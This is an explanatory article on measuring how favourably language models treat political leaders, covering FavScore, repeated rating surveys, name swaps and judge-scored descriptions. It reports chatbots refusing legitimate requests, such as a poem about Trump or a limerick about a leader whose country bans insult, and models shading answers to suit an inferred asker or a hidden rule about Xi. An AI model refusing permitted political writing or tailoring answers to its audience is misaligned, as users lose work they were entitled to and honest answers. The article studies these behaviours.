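# Measuring how favourably language models treat heads of state

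## What a favourability score is meant to measure

A favourability score measures how positively a language model rates or describes a political leader, usually on a scale from -1 to +1 or from 1 to 5. Researchers get it by asking the model for a rating or by scoring texts it writes. In two related tests, they swap one leader's name for another's in a fixed sentence and count the requests for criticism that the model refuses. In this research, "heads of state" loosely means presidents, monarchs, prime ministers and anyone else at the top of a government.

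The reasons for wanting such a score are mostly practical. People use chatbots to learn about politics, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that this only works if they trust ChatGPT to be objective. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado worries that models which all lean one way would narrow the range of views people meet. He also expects a split between people who treat AI text as authoritative and people who dismiss it as manipulation. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on a policy statement about companies that train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons (Calvert, *Chilling Political Dissent*, 2026). Heads of state raise a further worry because some of them punish criticism at home, and chatbots may apply similar limits to users in other countries. ABC News' *AI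 chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives the example of a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants protest material about China or Saudi Arabia. She loses out if a chatbot acts as though those countries' speech laws applied to her.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The answer consists of all the tokens added by the time this process stops.

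The prompt is the text given to the model, including the question and any instructions about the form of the answer, such as "reply with one number". A developer or operator often adds a system prompt before it, containing standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. A line in the system prompt about staying neutral on politicians could change a favourability score even if the model stayed the same.

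Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Suppose a model rating a leader from 1 to 5 gives "4" a probability of 40%, "3" a probability of 35% and "2" a probability of 25%. At temperature zero, the software picks the most likely token, so the answer is 4 practically every time. If the software instead samples from these probabilities unchanged, the ratings average about 3.15 over many runs. Temperature zero keeps the model's underlying uncertainty out of the results but, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, does not reduce it.

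The probabilities come from two broad stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of web documents. Rozado calls the result a base model and notes that companies rarely offer one to the public because it tends not to follow instructions. In the second stage, post-training, contractors write examples of good answers, people or other AI systems grade the model's own attempts, and developers adjust the model toward the answers with high grades. This teaches the model how to answer and what to decline. A sentence about a president therefore reflects both the documents that mention him and later training on how to discuss politicians, and a researcher cannot separate the two influences from the sentence alone.

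### The poems of 2023

Public argument about how favourably language models treat political leaders grew quickly after a Twitter user posted ChatGPT's responses to two matching requests at the start of February 2023, two months after OpenAI released it. ChatGPT had declined to write a poem about the positive attributes of Donald Trump but had written one about Joe Biden, then the president. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (Guynn, 2023) quoted from both responses. ChatGPT said in its refusal that it was not programmed to produce "partisan, biased or political" content, and its poem called Biden "a leader with a heart so true".

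The post drew 29 million views, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI but had since cut ties with it, called the matter "a serious concern". According to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*, OpenAI had never trained the model, or written a rule, to avoid him. Semafor guessed that human graders had marked down incendiary answers and that the model had overgeneralised, since a great deal of online text about Trump is incendiary. If that is right, the refusal came from the way people write about Trump, and the model might have responded the same way to any equally divisive politician.

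Two prompts with one answer each were not enough to check this guess. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reproduced the refusal in mid-April 2023, but found in early May that ChatGPT would now write the Trump poem. The paper's own tests, which dealt with policies, already used a more reliable method. They gave the chatbot each political statement and its opposite, opened a new chat every time, presented each statement three times, and checked whether the order of the pair mattered. Tests on politicians also moved toward fixed prompts, and toward long lists of names. Rozado, for instance, scored model-written text about 290 public figures, including Western heads of government.

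### Four things that go by the name of bias

The poem episode involved a refusal, which many people took as evidence of dislike. Refusal and dislike are distinct, and studies of leaders use the word "bias" for at least four different things.

One thing a favourability score can measure is sentiment, meaning whether a text about a leader, or just the part about the leader, is positive, neutral or negative. Human readers can label this, but researchers often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output. Rozado's judge model gave scores of -1, 0 or +1. An account of a deadly flood can be negative overall even if it praises the president's response, so it matters whether the score covers the whole text or only the part about the leader.

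A favourability score can also measure the rating a model gives when asked for one directly. Researchers usually do this with a forced-choice question, which allows only listed answers, such as four grades of approval or yes and no.

A model can also write criticism of one leader more readily than of another. Studies measure this by counting refusals, meaning responses that do not do what the user asked. They differ on whether a carefully balanced answer to a request for one-sided criticism counts as a refusal.

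Finally, a model can treat the same text differently depending on whose name is in it. In a name swap, the researcher changes only the leader's name and compares the responses.

These can differ widely for the same leader. Suppose President Davor Telek governs Marenia, a republic where insulting the president is a crime. A researcher asks a model to rate him from 1 to 5, and it gives him a 2. She asks for a short biography and gets dates, offices and two elections, in a tone that any judge would mark as neutral. She asks for a mocking limerick, and the model declines and mentions Marenian law, although it has just written one about the leader of a neighbouring country. Then she asks it to grade a paragraph from a speech on pensions for clarity. It gives the paragraph 7 out of 10 whether she attributes it to Telek or to the neighbouring leader.

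The model rates Telek poorly, writes a neutral biography of him, gives a refusal that protects him, and shows no difference on the speech test. These results are compatible, even though they suggest different answers about whether the model is biased for or against him. Biographies have a conventional tone whatever the subject has done. A refusal can come from caution about legal trouble rather than approval of Telek; the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes models that advised against protest and gave safety as the reason, without praising the government. OpenAI makes a related point that people's bias lies in what they emphasise or leave out as well as in what they believe. Its test scores five forms of political bias separately, including stated opinions, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals.

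*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends settling such matters before testing, by starting from the broad idea, narrowing it to an explicit definition, and only then building the instrument. It criticises evaluators of AI systems for tending to skip the definition. Researchers then mistake an argument over definitions for one over technique. One team could report that the model favours Telek because it will not mock him, and another that it disfavours him because it rates him 2. These teams define favourability differently, so repeating either test would not resolve their disagreement.

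Even with a definition, a single score is not enough to show bias. Telek's score of 2 has to be compared with either another leader's score or the score an unbiased model would give him, and the latter is hard to establish.

### What goes into a score

Test theory treats any score as the sum of the thing the tester wants and the errors that came with it. For a leader's favourability, a workable version is:

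*observed score = the model's disposition toward the leader + effect of wording + effect of the answer scale + effect of the scorer + chance*

Each later section examines one part of this sum, and an invented example shows why the parts need to be separated. Suppose the model's disposition toward Telek is worth 2.5 on the scale from 1 to 5, which is mild disapproval. The prompt introduces him as the man who led Marenia through a hard decade, which adds 0.4. The answer options start with "excellent", and the model's tendency to pick options near the top of a list adds 0.3. The model gives a hedged answer, and a strict judge model takes off 0.2 when converting it to a number. Chance adds 0.1. The observed score is therefore 3.1, which looks like mild approval.

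Repeating the test and averaging the results reduces only the last term. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain this limit with human height. Many readings from a decent ruler average out to a person's true height because the errors fall on both sides. But on dating websites, men and women both overstate their heights, men more often and by more, so collecting more profiles doesn't reduce the error. Telek's score would settle at 3.0 after enough repeats, still half a point too high.

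If the flattering introduction adds 0.4 to every leader's score, the researcher can remove its effect by subtracting one leader's score from another's. This doesn't work if the effect differs by leader. Suppose the neighbour's disposition score is also 2.5, but the phrase about a hard decade doesn't raise her measured score, perhaps because her country had an easy one. The comparison then shows a gap of 0.4 that looks like favouritism, even though the model's disposition towards both leaders is the same.

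Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or slightly rewords it. Researchers often report only the repeating half. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows with simulated data how much this can leave out. In the simulation, three language models grade 120 short requests by learners of English, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Runs with the same model and wording agree closely, at a median of .93, where 1 is perfect. Kishore then asks how well a single grade would hold up under another acceptable wording and another model. The measure for this, with leaders in place of the learners' requests, is:

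*variance from real differences between leaders ÷ (that variance + variance from everything that reorders them)*

It is .74 with one run and only .78 with five. Four calls spread over two wordings and two models raise it to .88.

Messing treats the uncertainty of an average score as a sum of separate parts, and adding questions shrinks only the part that comes from differences between questions. Shrinking the part from wording takes more wordings, and shrinking the part from the scorer takes more judge models. A researcher who uses ten thousand questions, one wording and one judge will therefore report a very narrow margin of error that leaves out two main sources of uncertainty, the wording and the judge.

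Validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is meant to measure, and a reliable score can lack it completely. To show this, Kishore deliberately built a flaw into the simulated data by having the models give extra credit for length. Reliability and agreement with human graders both stayed high, and only a direct check of the scores against length exposed the problem. A favourability score could likewise track the wealth of a leader's country and still be perfectly repeatable.

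Wallach and colleagues list several kinds of evidence about validity, and most of them apply to ratings of leaders. Telek's rating should roughly agree with other sound measures of the same thing. It should also differ from measures of other things. If every leader's rating matches the model's rating of their country's economy, the researcher has probably measured the model's opinions of economies. Telek's rating should also predict something outside the test, such as how the model writes about Telek when a user asks for help with a school essay.

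Scores in the middle of the scale need careful interpretation. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that random answers to a political questionnaire average out to the centre. Similarly, a model that picks at random from 1 to 5 will give Telek an average score of 3, the same as a model that weighs his record and finds it mixed.

The remaining term, the disposition itself, is the least settled. It need not be a belief. It can be read modestly as the average score across all the ways of asking that a researcher would accept as equally good. But Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that a model's answers to political questions depend partly on who appears to be asking. They compare this to the long-known interviewer effects in surveys, where people's answers depend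 on who is interviewing them. If a model gives Telek a 2 when the prompt reads like a researcher's and a 4 when it reads like a supporter's, his average is 3, a score that neither the researcher nor the supporter would see.

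## Asking the model to rate a leader

The most direct way to find out how a model rates a leader is to ask it the questions that pollsters ask voters. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) does this for the leaders of 197 states and calls the resulting score FavScore. It tests whether models prefer democratic leaders to authoritarian ones, so its questions have to make sense for both Emmanuel Macron and Kim Jong Un.

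### The questions

The questions come from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, the American National Election Studies, and the Eurobarometer, which polls citizens of the European Union. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reviewed more than 300 questions and ended up with 39. Four are about overall approval, such as whether the model approves of how the leader is handling the job. Ten cover policy areas from the economy to immigration, and 17 cover character and ability. Four are about emotions (anger, fear, hope and pride), and four are about where the country is heading under the leader.

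They left out questions that inherently favour one kind of government, such as those about civil rights, which suit democrats, or control of the economy, which suit autocrats. They also replaced questions of fact with questions of opinion, asking whether the model approves of a leader's handling of the economy rather than whether the leader is boosting it. This makes sense, because a model with no leaning could still answer the factual question correctly.

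Some of the questions about ability are a poor measure of approval. They include whether the leader can get things done, provides strong leadership and is willing to make hard decisions. A model could answer yes to all three about a dictator while condemning everything he did. Each question counts equally toward the score, so a ruthless but effective leader can gain points that few readers would interpret as favour.

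The wording of the questions may also affect the scores. Most of the approval questions offer both options ("approve or disapprove"), because people tend to agree with one-sided questions and models might do the same. The 17 questions about character and ability offer only the flattering option, as in "Do you think he is honest and trustworthy?" A model that tends to agree would give every leader a somewhat inflated score. This inflation would cancel out in comparisons between leaders, as long as the tendency was equally strong for all of them.

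### From 39 answers to one number

Each prompt contains one question about one leader and four possible answers: strongly disapprove, disapprove, approve and strongly approve. The model has to write out its reasoning before picking an answer. This order matters because the answer will tend to fit the reasoning already written. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report no version of the test without the reasoning, so the size of this effect is unknown.

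The researchers set the temperature to zero and asked each model each question once per language, because they couldn't afford repeats. That still meant 7,683 prompts per model in English alone. A single run is reasonable for comparing large groups, since odd answers mostly average out over dozens of leaders, but it is riskier for ranking individual leaders. The paper's charts show a margin of error for individual leaders, based on the spread of answers about each leader across the questions. This margin doesn't measure how much the score would change if the questions were worded differently.

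To turn the answers into a score, they number the grades from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 4 (strongly approve) and rescale them:

*s = (x − 2.5) / 1.5*

Here x is the grade, 2.5 is the middle of the scale, and s runs from -1 to +1. A leader's FavScore is the average of s over all the answers. Suppose a model gives these answers about President Telek of Marenia:

| Answer | x | s | Number of answers | Total |
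|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly approve | 4 | +1.00 | 3 | +3.00 |
| Approve | 3 | +0.33 | 14 | +4.67 |
| Disapprove | 2 | -0.33 | 18 | -6.00 |
| Strongly disapprove | 1 | -1.00 | 4 | -4.00 |

The totals add up to -2.33, and dividing by 39 gives a FavScore of -0.06, which is very slightly unfavourable. Raising one answer by one grade would increase the score by about 0.017.

### What eight models answered in English

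Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the leaders with the V-Dem dataset, which classifies countries into four regime types from closed autocracy to liberal democracy. They merged the two autocratic types into one group and the two democratic types into another. Their list has no type for 22 mostly small states, which leaves 175 leaders to compare. They ran the test in May 2025, on models that companies have since replaced.

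| Model | Developer | Authoritarian leaders | Democratic leaders | Gap | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, US | -0.0284 | 0.1225 | 0.1509 | 0.1572 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, US | -0.0942 | 0.0549 | 0.1491 | 0.1506 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, US | 0.0592 | 0.2082 | 0.1490 | 0.1490 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google, US | -0.1463 | -0.0058 | 0.1405 | 0.1434 |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI, US | -0.0461 | 0.1907 | 0.2368 | 0.2372 |
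| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek, China | 0.0246 | 0.2017 | 0.1771 | 0.1907 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, China | -0.0846 | 0.1091 | 0.1937 | 0.1959 |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral, France | -0.2076 | -0.0209 | 0.1867 | 0.1867 |

All eight models give democratic leaders a higher average score, by between 0.14 and 0.24. GPT-4o's gap of 0.15 is equivalent to grading the average democratic leader one step higher on about nine of the 39 questions. Grok's gap, the largest, is equivalent to about 14 questions. The two Chinese models favour democratic leaders by more than most of the American ones do. Claude's figures deserve less weight because it gave no usable answer to about a third of the questions. The gap is smaller in Mandarin for six of the eight models.

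The gap between a model's average scores for democratic and authoritarian leaders is more informative than the scores themselves. Gemini and Ministral put the average democratic leader just below zero, while Llama and DeepSeek put the average authoritarian leader just above it. Llama rates authoritarian leaders higher on average than Ministral rates democratic ones, but the two models may differ in how generously they grade everybody, so these scores don't show that Llama favours autocrats or that Ministral disfavours democrats. The gap removes this difference because it compares leaders graded by the same model.

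Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't report a test of whether the English gap could have arisen by chance. Chance alone probably wouldn't produce a gap in the same direction in eight models, though models trained on similar text aren't eight independent pieces of evidence. The gap also isn't a bias in itself, since a fair-minded person might well approve less of leaders who rig elections.

The last column of the table gives the Wasserstein distance, which compares all the scores in the two groups, not just their averages. If each group's scores were a pile of sand spread along a line from -1 to +1, the distance would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the share of the sand moved times how far it moves. For groups of equal size, the distance is the average absolute difference between scores at the same position when each group is sorted from lowest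 to highest.

Suppose three authoritarian leaders score -0.3, 0 and 0.3, and three democratic leaders score -0.1, 0 and 0.1. Both averages are zero. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the distance is about 0.13. The distance is above zero because the authoritarian leaders' scores are more spread out, which the averages don't show.

In the English results, the distance adds little information because it nearly equals the gap for every model. For Llama and Ministral, the two match to four decimal places. This can only happen if the democratic leaders are ahead at practically every rank, from the lowest-rated to the highest-rated. The lead could still be much bigger at some ranks than at others. For example, a few dictators with very low ratings could account for much of it, and this would not be visible in either number.

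### No neutral answer

FavScore has no neutral option and no "don't know". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues chose four grades because this was one of the most common formats in the surveys they drew on, and because a single format makes the answers comparable. However, polls of people often include an option for those who have no opinion. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) tested whether models could predict favourability polls for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, and notes that those polls typically included "Haven't heard enough" as an answer.

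Such an option would matter more for FavScore than for a poll about Trump. The 197 leaders include Carlos Vila Nova of São Tomé and Príncipe. A model has probably seen very little text about his handling of social security, but it still has to approve or disapprove of it.

Suppose a model has no view on 20 of the 39 questions about Telek. If it could answer "neutral", these questions would add nothing to his score. If it answers "approve" to all 20 instead, his score rises by 0.17, and if it answers "disapprove" to all 20, his score falls by 0.17. The choice of default answer alone can therefore move his score by 0.34, which is more than any gap in the table.

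This wouldn't affect the gap if the model used the same fallback for every leader. But a model with little information about a leader may base its fallback on the country, answering "approve" for democracies and "disapprove" for autocracies. Part of the gap would then come from leaders the model has almost no information about. Researchers could check this by testing whether the gap is larger among obscure leaders than among famous ones.

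Models can take the middle position very often when allowed to. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured whether newer models support or oppose politicians' social media posts. GPT-5.6 supported 4% of posts from Russia's ruling party and opposed 17%, so it took neither side on 79%. It supported 42% of posts from the Russian opposition and opposed 2%, taking neither side on 56%. The posts on which it took a side show a clear lean towards the opposition. A forced choice would have made it take a side on the rest too, and it might not have split them in the same proportions. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) cites earlier research by Röttger and others in which models' political positions changed once they could answer freely.

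Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did add a neutral option to a different questionnaire, the F-scale, for three of the models, in both languages. Adorno and others published the F-scale in 1950 to measure authoritarian attitudes in people. It has 30 statements, such as that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn, and normally six grades of agreement. Adding a seventh, neutral grade moved the average answer by at most about a third of a grade, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

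This is weak evidence about FavScore. With six grades, the two nearest the middle sit at -0.2 and +0.2 on a scale from -1 to +1, so removing the neutral option shifts a neutral answer less than it does with four grades, where they sit at -0.33 and +0.33. The F-scale also consists of general statements, so the model never has to judge a person it has no information about. Thirty answers per test are also too few to rule out a shift that matters. The largest change, for Llama in English, is more than 0.1 on FavScore's scale, while the smallest gap between democratic and authoritarian leaders is 0.14.

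### Fear and anger

Two of FavScore's questions are about whether a leader's actions evoke anger or fear. A yes to either is unfavourable, whereas a yes to most of the other questions is favourable. Survey researchers usually reverse-score such answers, turning a 4 into a 1 and a 3 into a 2 before averaging. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give one formula for all the answers and don't state whether they reversed these two first. They may well have done so in their code.

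Whether the fear question's score should have been reversed depends on the answer options. The FavScore prompt printed in the paper offers grades of approval. If the fear question used the same grades, "strongly disapprove" could mean either that the leader doesn't evoke fear or that the model disapproves of the leader. Reversing the score would be right only in the first case. The reasoning each model wrote before its grade should make the intended meaning clear.

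The choice can noticeably change a single leader's score. Suppose Telek's 14 "approve" answers include the ones about fear and anger, and those two answers mean that he does evoke these emotions. Reversing them would lower his score from -0.06 to -0.09. If both answers had been "strongly approve", each would drop from +1 to -1, and his score would fall by 4/39, or about 0.10. A change of that size could move a leader well up or down a ranking.

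Failing to reverse the answers would probably understate the paper's main finding, the lead of democratic leaders over authoritarian ones. Suppose a model mildly agrees that authoritarian leaders evoke fear and anger, and mildly disagrees that democratic leaders do. Without reversal, these answers shrink the democratic lead by 0.034. With reversal, they widen it by 0.034. So if Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't reverse the answers, the lead should be about 0.07 larger than they report. This uncertainty calls for care with individual scores, but gives little reason to doubt that the lead exists.

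### Six leaders and thousands of runs

In *Do language models favor their home countries?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked about far fewer leaders and repeated their questions far more often. The leaders were Xi Jinping, Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin, Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Emmanuel Macron. The main results concern four policy areas: domestic policy, international relations, human rights and the environment. The scale runs from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable), with 3 as neutral.

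Unlike FavScore's prompts, this one casts the model as "a political respondent analyzing international politics", asks it 72 questions at once (42 about leaders and 30 about countries and international organisations), and requires numbers with no explanation. Because the model writes all the grades in one response, it may already have graded Xi when it reaches Macron, and could grade Macron by comparison. Chang and colleagues randomised the order of the questions, which stops any one leader from always coming first, but the grades still aren't independent of each other, as they are with FavScore's separate prompts.

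*Do language models favor their home countries?* reports 5,000 answers from GPT-4o, 1,200 from DeepSeek, 3,000 from Grok and 10,000 from Mistral, all collected over three days in March 2025. The sample sizes differ because some of the services could process more requests in that time. They add up to 19,200, but the paper's statistical tables imply about 31,250 responses. One passage also names the OpenAI model as GPT-4o mini, which is smaller than GPT-4o.

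With this many responses, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Mistral and Grok differ by only a twentieth of a grade on Trump's domestic policies, yet the difference is significant. It would probably appear again if someone reran the same prompt, but thousands of runs of one prompt can't show whether it would remain if the prompt were reworded.

In a separate check on the "don't know" problem, Chang and colleagues added three invented leaders (Elena Vostrikov, Jamal Okech and Matías del Sol) and told the models to answer -99 for anyone they didn't recognise. GPT-4o and DeepSeek picked out the invented names at least 99.8% of the time. Models can evidently separate unfamiliarity from neutrality when the prompt allows both answers. A similar option would be easy to add to FavScore, though a model can recognise a leader's name and still lack information about his education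 policy.

### Absolute and relative bias

Chang and colleagues use "bias" in two senses. Absolute bias is a difference in how one model rates different leaders, such as DeepSeek rating Macron above Xi. Relative bias is a difference in how different models rate the same leader, such as DeepSeek rating Xi higher than GPT-4o does.

In English, all four models rated Macron, Biden and Zelenskyy above neutral and Putin and Trump below it. They also rated Xi below neutral, except for DeepSeek. DeepSeek still rated Macron above Xi, and it put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. So it doesn't favour China's leader in the absolute sense, but it does in the relative sense. The table shows how much higher DeepSeek's rating is than each of the other models' ratings, on the question about overall opinion of the leader:

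| Leader | Compared with Mistral | Compared with GPT-4o | Compared with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi | +1.06 | +1.38 | +1.64 |
| Putin | +0.70 | +0.46 | +1.17 |
| Trump | +0.60 | +0.57 | +0.78 |
| Macron | +0.76 | +0.35 | +0.99 |
| Zelenskyy | 0.00 | +0.11 | -0.01 |
| Biden | -0.01 | -0.28 | +0.21 |

DeepSeek's lead is largest for Xi in every column, but it also rates Putin, Trump and Macron higher than the other models do. Its high rating of Xi may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to give higher ratings. A simple correction is to subtract its average lead on the other five leaders. This leaves a lead for Xi of 0.65 points over Mistral, 1.14 over GPT-4o and 1.01 over Grok. These differences are still large on a five-point scale, but smaller than those in the raw ratings.

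The result also depends on the question. DeepSeek and GPT-4o give practically the same rating for Xi's success in increasing China's global influence, but GPT-4o rates Putin half a grade higher than DeepSeek does on the same question. GPT-4o seems to rate these leaders as effective even though it rates them unfavourably in general. FavScore's questions about ability have the same problem. The choice of questions could therefore make DeepSeek's relative bias toward Putin disappear, or even reverse.

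Home-country favouritism explains little about the ratings, except DeepSeek's. Mistral is French, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o both rated Macron higher than it did. The two American models rated one American president above neutral and the other below. Grok gave the lowest ratings overall but rated Zelenskyy very positively, while Elon Musk, who runs Grok's developer, xAI, was publicly attacking him.

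A high rating of Xi from DeepSeek might reflect the text it learned from or rules it picked up in post-training. Chang and colleagues found some evidence of such rules when they asked DeepSeek to explain its ratings. In one case, its reasoning included a reminder to avoid commenting on Xi's domestic policies, and its answer then declared firm support for his leadership. If a rule like this produced the rating, the rating reflects how DeepSeek handles a sensitive topic more than how it weighs Xi's record.

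### Do ratings predict agreement with falsehoods?

Chang and colleagues also tried to show that the favourability ratings from their questionnaire predict whether a model will agree with false claims about a leader. They took claims from fact-checking websites and divided them into flattering ones, such as "As a strong leader, Vladimir Putin rides bears", and hostile ones, such as the claim that Xi was under house arrest during a military coup.

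The prompt first told the model how favourable it was toward one of the leaders, using one of the five grades. The model then rated the leaders, as a check that it had taken on the attitude, and rated its agreement with each claim. Chang and colleagues collected 500 responses at each grade from DeepSeek and GPT-4o and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is how much agreement changes with each extra grade of favourability.

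Both models agreed more with flattering claims as the assigned favourability went up. Their agreement with hostile claims mostly went down, but less regularly. DeepSeek rejected the hostile claims about Xi and Macron however unfavourable the prompt told it to be. GPT-4o's agreement with hostile claims changed only a little for any leader. Chang and colleagues think safety training makes models block attacks on people more readily than praise. If so, flattering propaganda would get through more easily than smears.

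The experiment assigned favourability instead of measuring it. A model told that it is very favourable toward Putin will probably play the part of a Putin supporter and agree with flattering claims about him. The experiment shows that models can follow such an instruction consistently, but not that DeepSeek's own higher rating of Xi leads it to accept more flattery about him than GPT-4o does. To test that, researchers would need to compare the ratings models give with their agreement with claims, without assigning an attitude in either case.

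The answer scale is also a problem here, because the models rated their agreement with claims on the same scale they used for leaders, where 5 stands for "very favorable", "strongly support" or "highly successful". A 4 for the claim about bears could mean that the model rates the claim as probably true or that it rates the sentiment favourably. Each leader also had only one or two claims of each kind. The only hostile claim about Macron is about his wife's gender, and a model might reject it because of how it handles gender, regardless of how it rates Macron.

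### Rating actions instead of people

A single rating of a leader lumps together policies, personality and reputation. Vasilyev avoided some of this by asking chatbots to score 40 actions of the last four US administrations. They scored each action from -5 to +5 for its net effect on the flourishing of the US population over 50 years. The prompt tied the size of a score to rough numbers of lives, shares of national income and changes to core institutions. Vasilyev also told the chatbots to judge each action separately from their view of the administration. The study used one configuration from Mistral, one from Google and three from Anthropic, and ran them twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026.

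The average scores were +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, -0.67 for those of Trump's first term and -2.95 for those of his second. All five configurations produced this order, with positive averages for Obama and Biden and negative averages for both Trump terms. When two configurations scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs only about 4% of the time. The pattern is therefore highly repeatable, and it appears in both the 2025 models and newer ones.

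The averages are harder to interpret, partly because they depend heavily on which actions are on the list. Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, helped Vasilyev select the most consequential ones. If Claude is more likely to select Obama's successes and Trump's controversies, the list itself will favour Obama. The chatbots' agreement can't rule this out, because they all scored the same list. People would also disagree about whether the effects of some actions were good or bad. For example, scores for the reshaping of the federal judiciary covered the whole range from -5 to +5.

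A low rating can also reflect what a leader has done, which is hard to rule out because every leader has a different record. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) avoided this problem by giving models identical policies and changing only who endorsed them, though it used states and the European Union instead of leaders. GPT-5's average approval was 80.5 when the United States endorsed the policies, 66.6 when China did and 63.2 when Russia did. Claude Sonnet and Gemini also gave clearly lower scores to policies endorsed by China or Russia, while DeepSeek did not show this pattern. At least for states, then, some models rate a policy lower because of who supports it.

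## Scoring what the model writes about a leader

People rarely ask a chatbot to grade a president on a four-point scale. They ask who he is or what he has done, and they read a few paragraphs. Open-ended tests imitate this in three steps. The researcher asks the model to describe a leader, passes the text to a scorer that turns it into a number, and averages the numbers over a group, such as all left-wing leaders:

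*group score = sum of the scores of all texts about the group ÷ number of texts*

The prompt doesn't reveal that anyone will score the answer, and the model can add context instead of choosing one of four grades. However, the result depends on a scorer that makes its own errors.

### Word lists, classifiers and judges

The simplest scorer is a word list. Software counts the words in a text that the list marks as positive or negative, and a common formula is:

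*score = (positive words − negative words) ÷ (positive words + negative words)*

Suppose a model writes that President Telek "condemned the killings, led the rescue after a deadly flood and cut poverty by half". In a list of positive and negative words, "condemned", "killings", "deadly", "flood" and "poverty" might be negative and only "rescue" positive. The score is then (1 − 5) ÷ 6, or −0.67, although every part of the sentence is to Telek's credit.

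Word lists are more useful for finding out whose vocabulary a text uses. Rozado collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in the US Congress use much more than Republicans do, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "illegal immigrants". He then counted both sets in models' policy recommendations and comments on public figures. Every conversational model he tested was closer to the Democrats' usage. To check the method, he applied it to a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of the outlets' political bias. He concedes that the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English. The count also can't show favour toward a particular leader, since a text full of Democratic vocabulary may still be hostile to a Democratic president.

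A trained sentiment classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, such as thousands of film reviews marked as positive or negative. It can use word order, so it may learn that "cut poverty" is positive. But it also learns patterns specific to its examples. "A devastating portrait of a brutal war" is praise in a film review, so a classifier trained on reviews could misread similar words in a president's biography.

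A researcher can tell a judge model, in ordinary language, to label the attitude toward Telek and ignore how grim the events are. The judge needs no labelled examples and can work in many languages. However, it learned from the same kind of politically loaded text as the models it scores, and it may not follow the instruction well.

### Nineteen models describe 3,991 people

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) used judge models on descriptions of 3,991 politically relevant people, which 19 models wrote in some or all of the six official languages of the United Nations.

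The names came from Pantheon, a database of more than 88,000 notable people that draws on Wikipedia. Buyl and colleagues kept people with a full name who were born after 1850, were still alive in 1920 or later, and had a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. They then ranked these people by popularity:

*popularity = ln(number of Wikipedia language editions) + ln(page views outside English) − ln(variation in page views over time)*

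The popularity score a person needed to be included depended on their occupation. All 234 activists, diplomats and political scientists were included. Politicians and military figures needed a score of 13, which 2,137 of them reached. People in occupations such as judge, writer and businessperson needed 15, and everybody else needed 16. The list therefore includes many heads of state, but also people such as the footballer Romelu Lukaku. It overrepresents Westerners, especially Americans, and underrepresents Africans, partly because of the rule about Wikipedia summaries.

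The researchers first prompted the model with "Tell me about" and a person's name, such as Edward Snowden. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The model had to choose from five labels between "very negative" and "very positive", which the researchers converted to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Claude's description of Snowden mentioned that some people see him as a hero and others as a traitor, and Claude labelled it neutral.

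Attributing the text to someone else made the models much less likely to refuse to label it. Buyl and colleagues had tried asking for a moral evaluation of each person before the label, but they dropped this because it often led to refusals. They tested different versions of the prompts on 200 people and kept the version with the fewest invalid answers. This method favours wording that models will answer, which may not be the wording that produces the most accurate labels.

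GPT-4o then compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary. About 14% of the responses failed because the model had refused or had described somebody else. Baichuan, a Chinese model, described a man named Dmitry Pavlov as a physiologist who worked with dogs, apparently confusing him with Ivan Pavlov. After two more filters, 257,417 of the 307,307 responses remained. The filters check that a description is about the right person and that the label is one of the five allowed, but not whether the label fits the description.

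### Differences by language and region

Most of the labels were positive or very positive, so a score above the middle of the scale is weak evidence of favour. An earlier version of the paper (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) found that Arabic and Chinese answers were the most positive on average and Russian answers the least.

Correcting for language by subtracting each language's average can create disagreements that don't exist. Nicholas Winton, who helped rescue Jewish children from the Nazis, was rated "very positive" by every combination of model and language. Suppose Chinese answers are 0.1 higher on average than English ones. Subtracting 0.1 from the Chinese scores would give Winton 0.9 in Chinese and leave him at 1 in English. This happens because the scale stops at 1, so a model can't rate Winton any higher in Chinese than in English.

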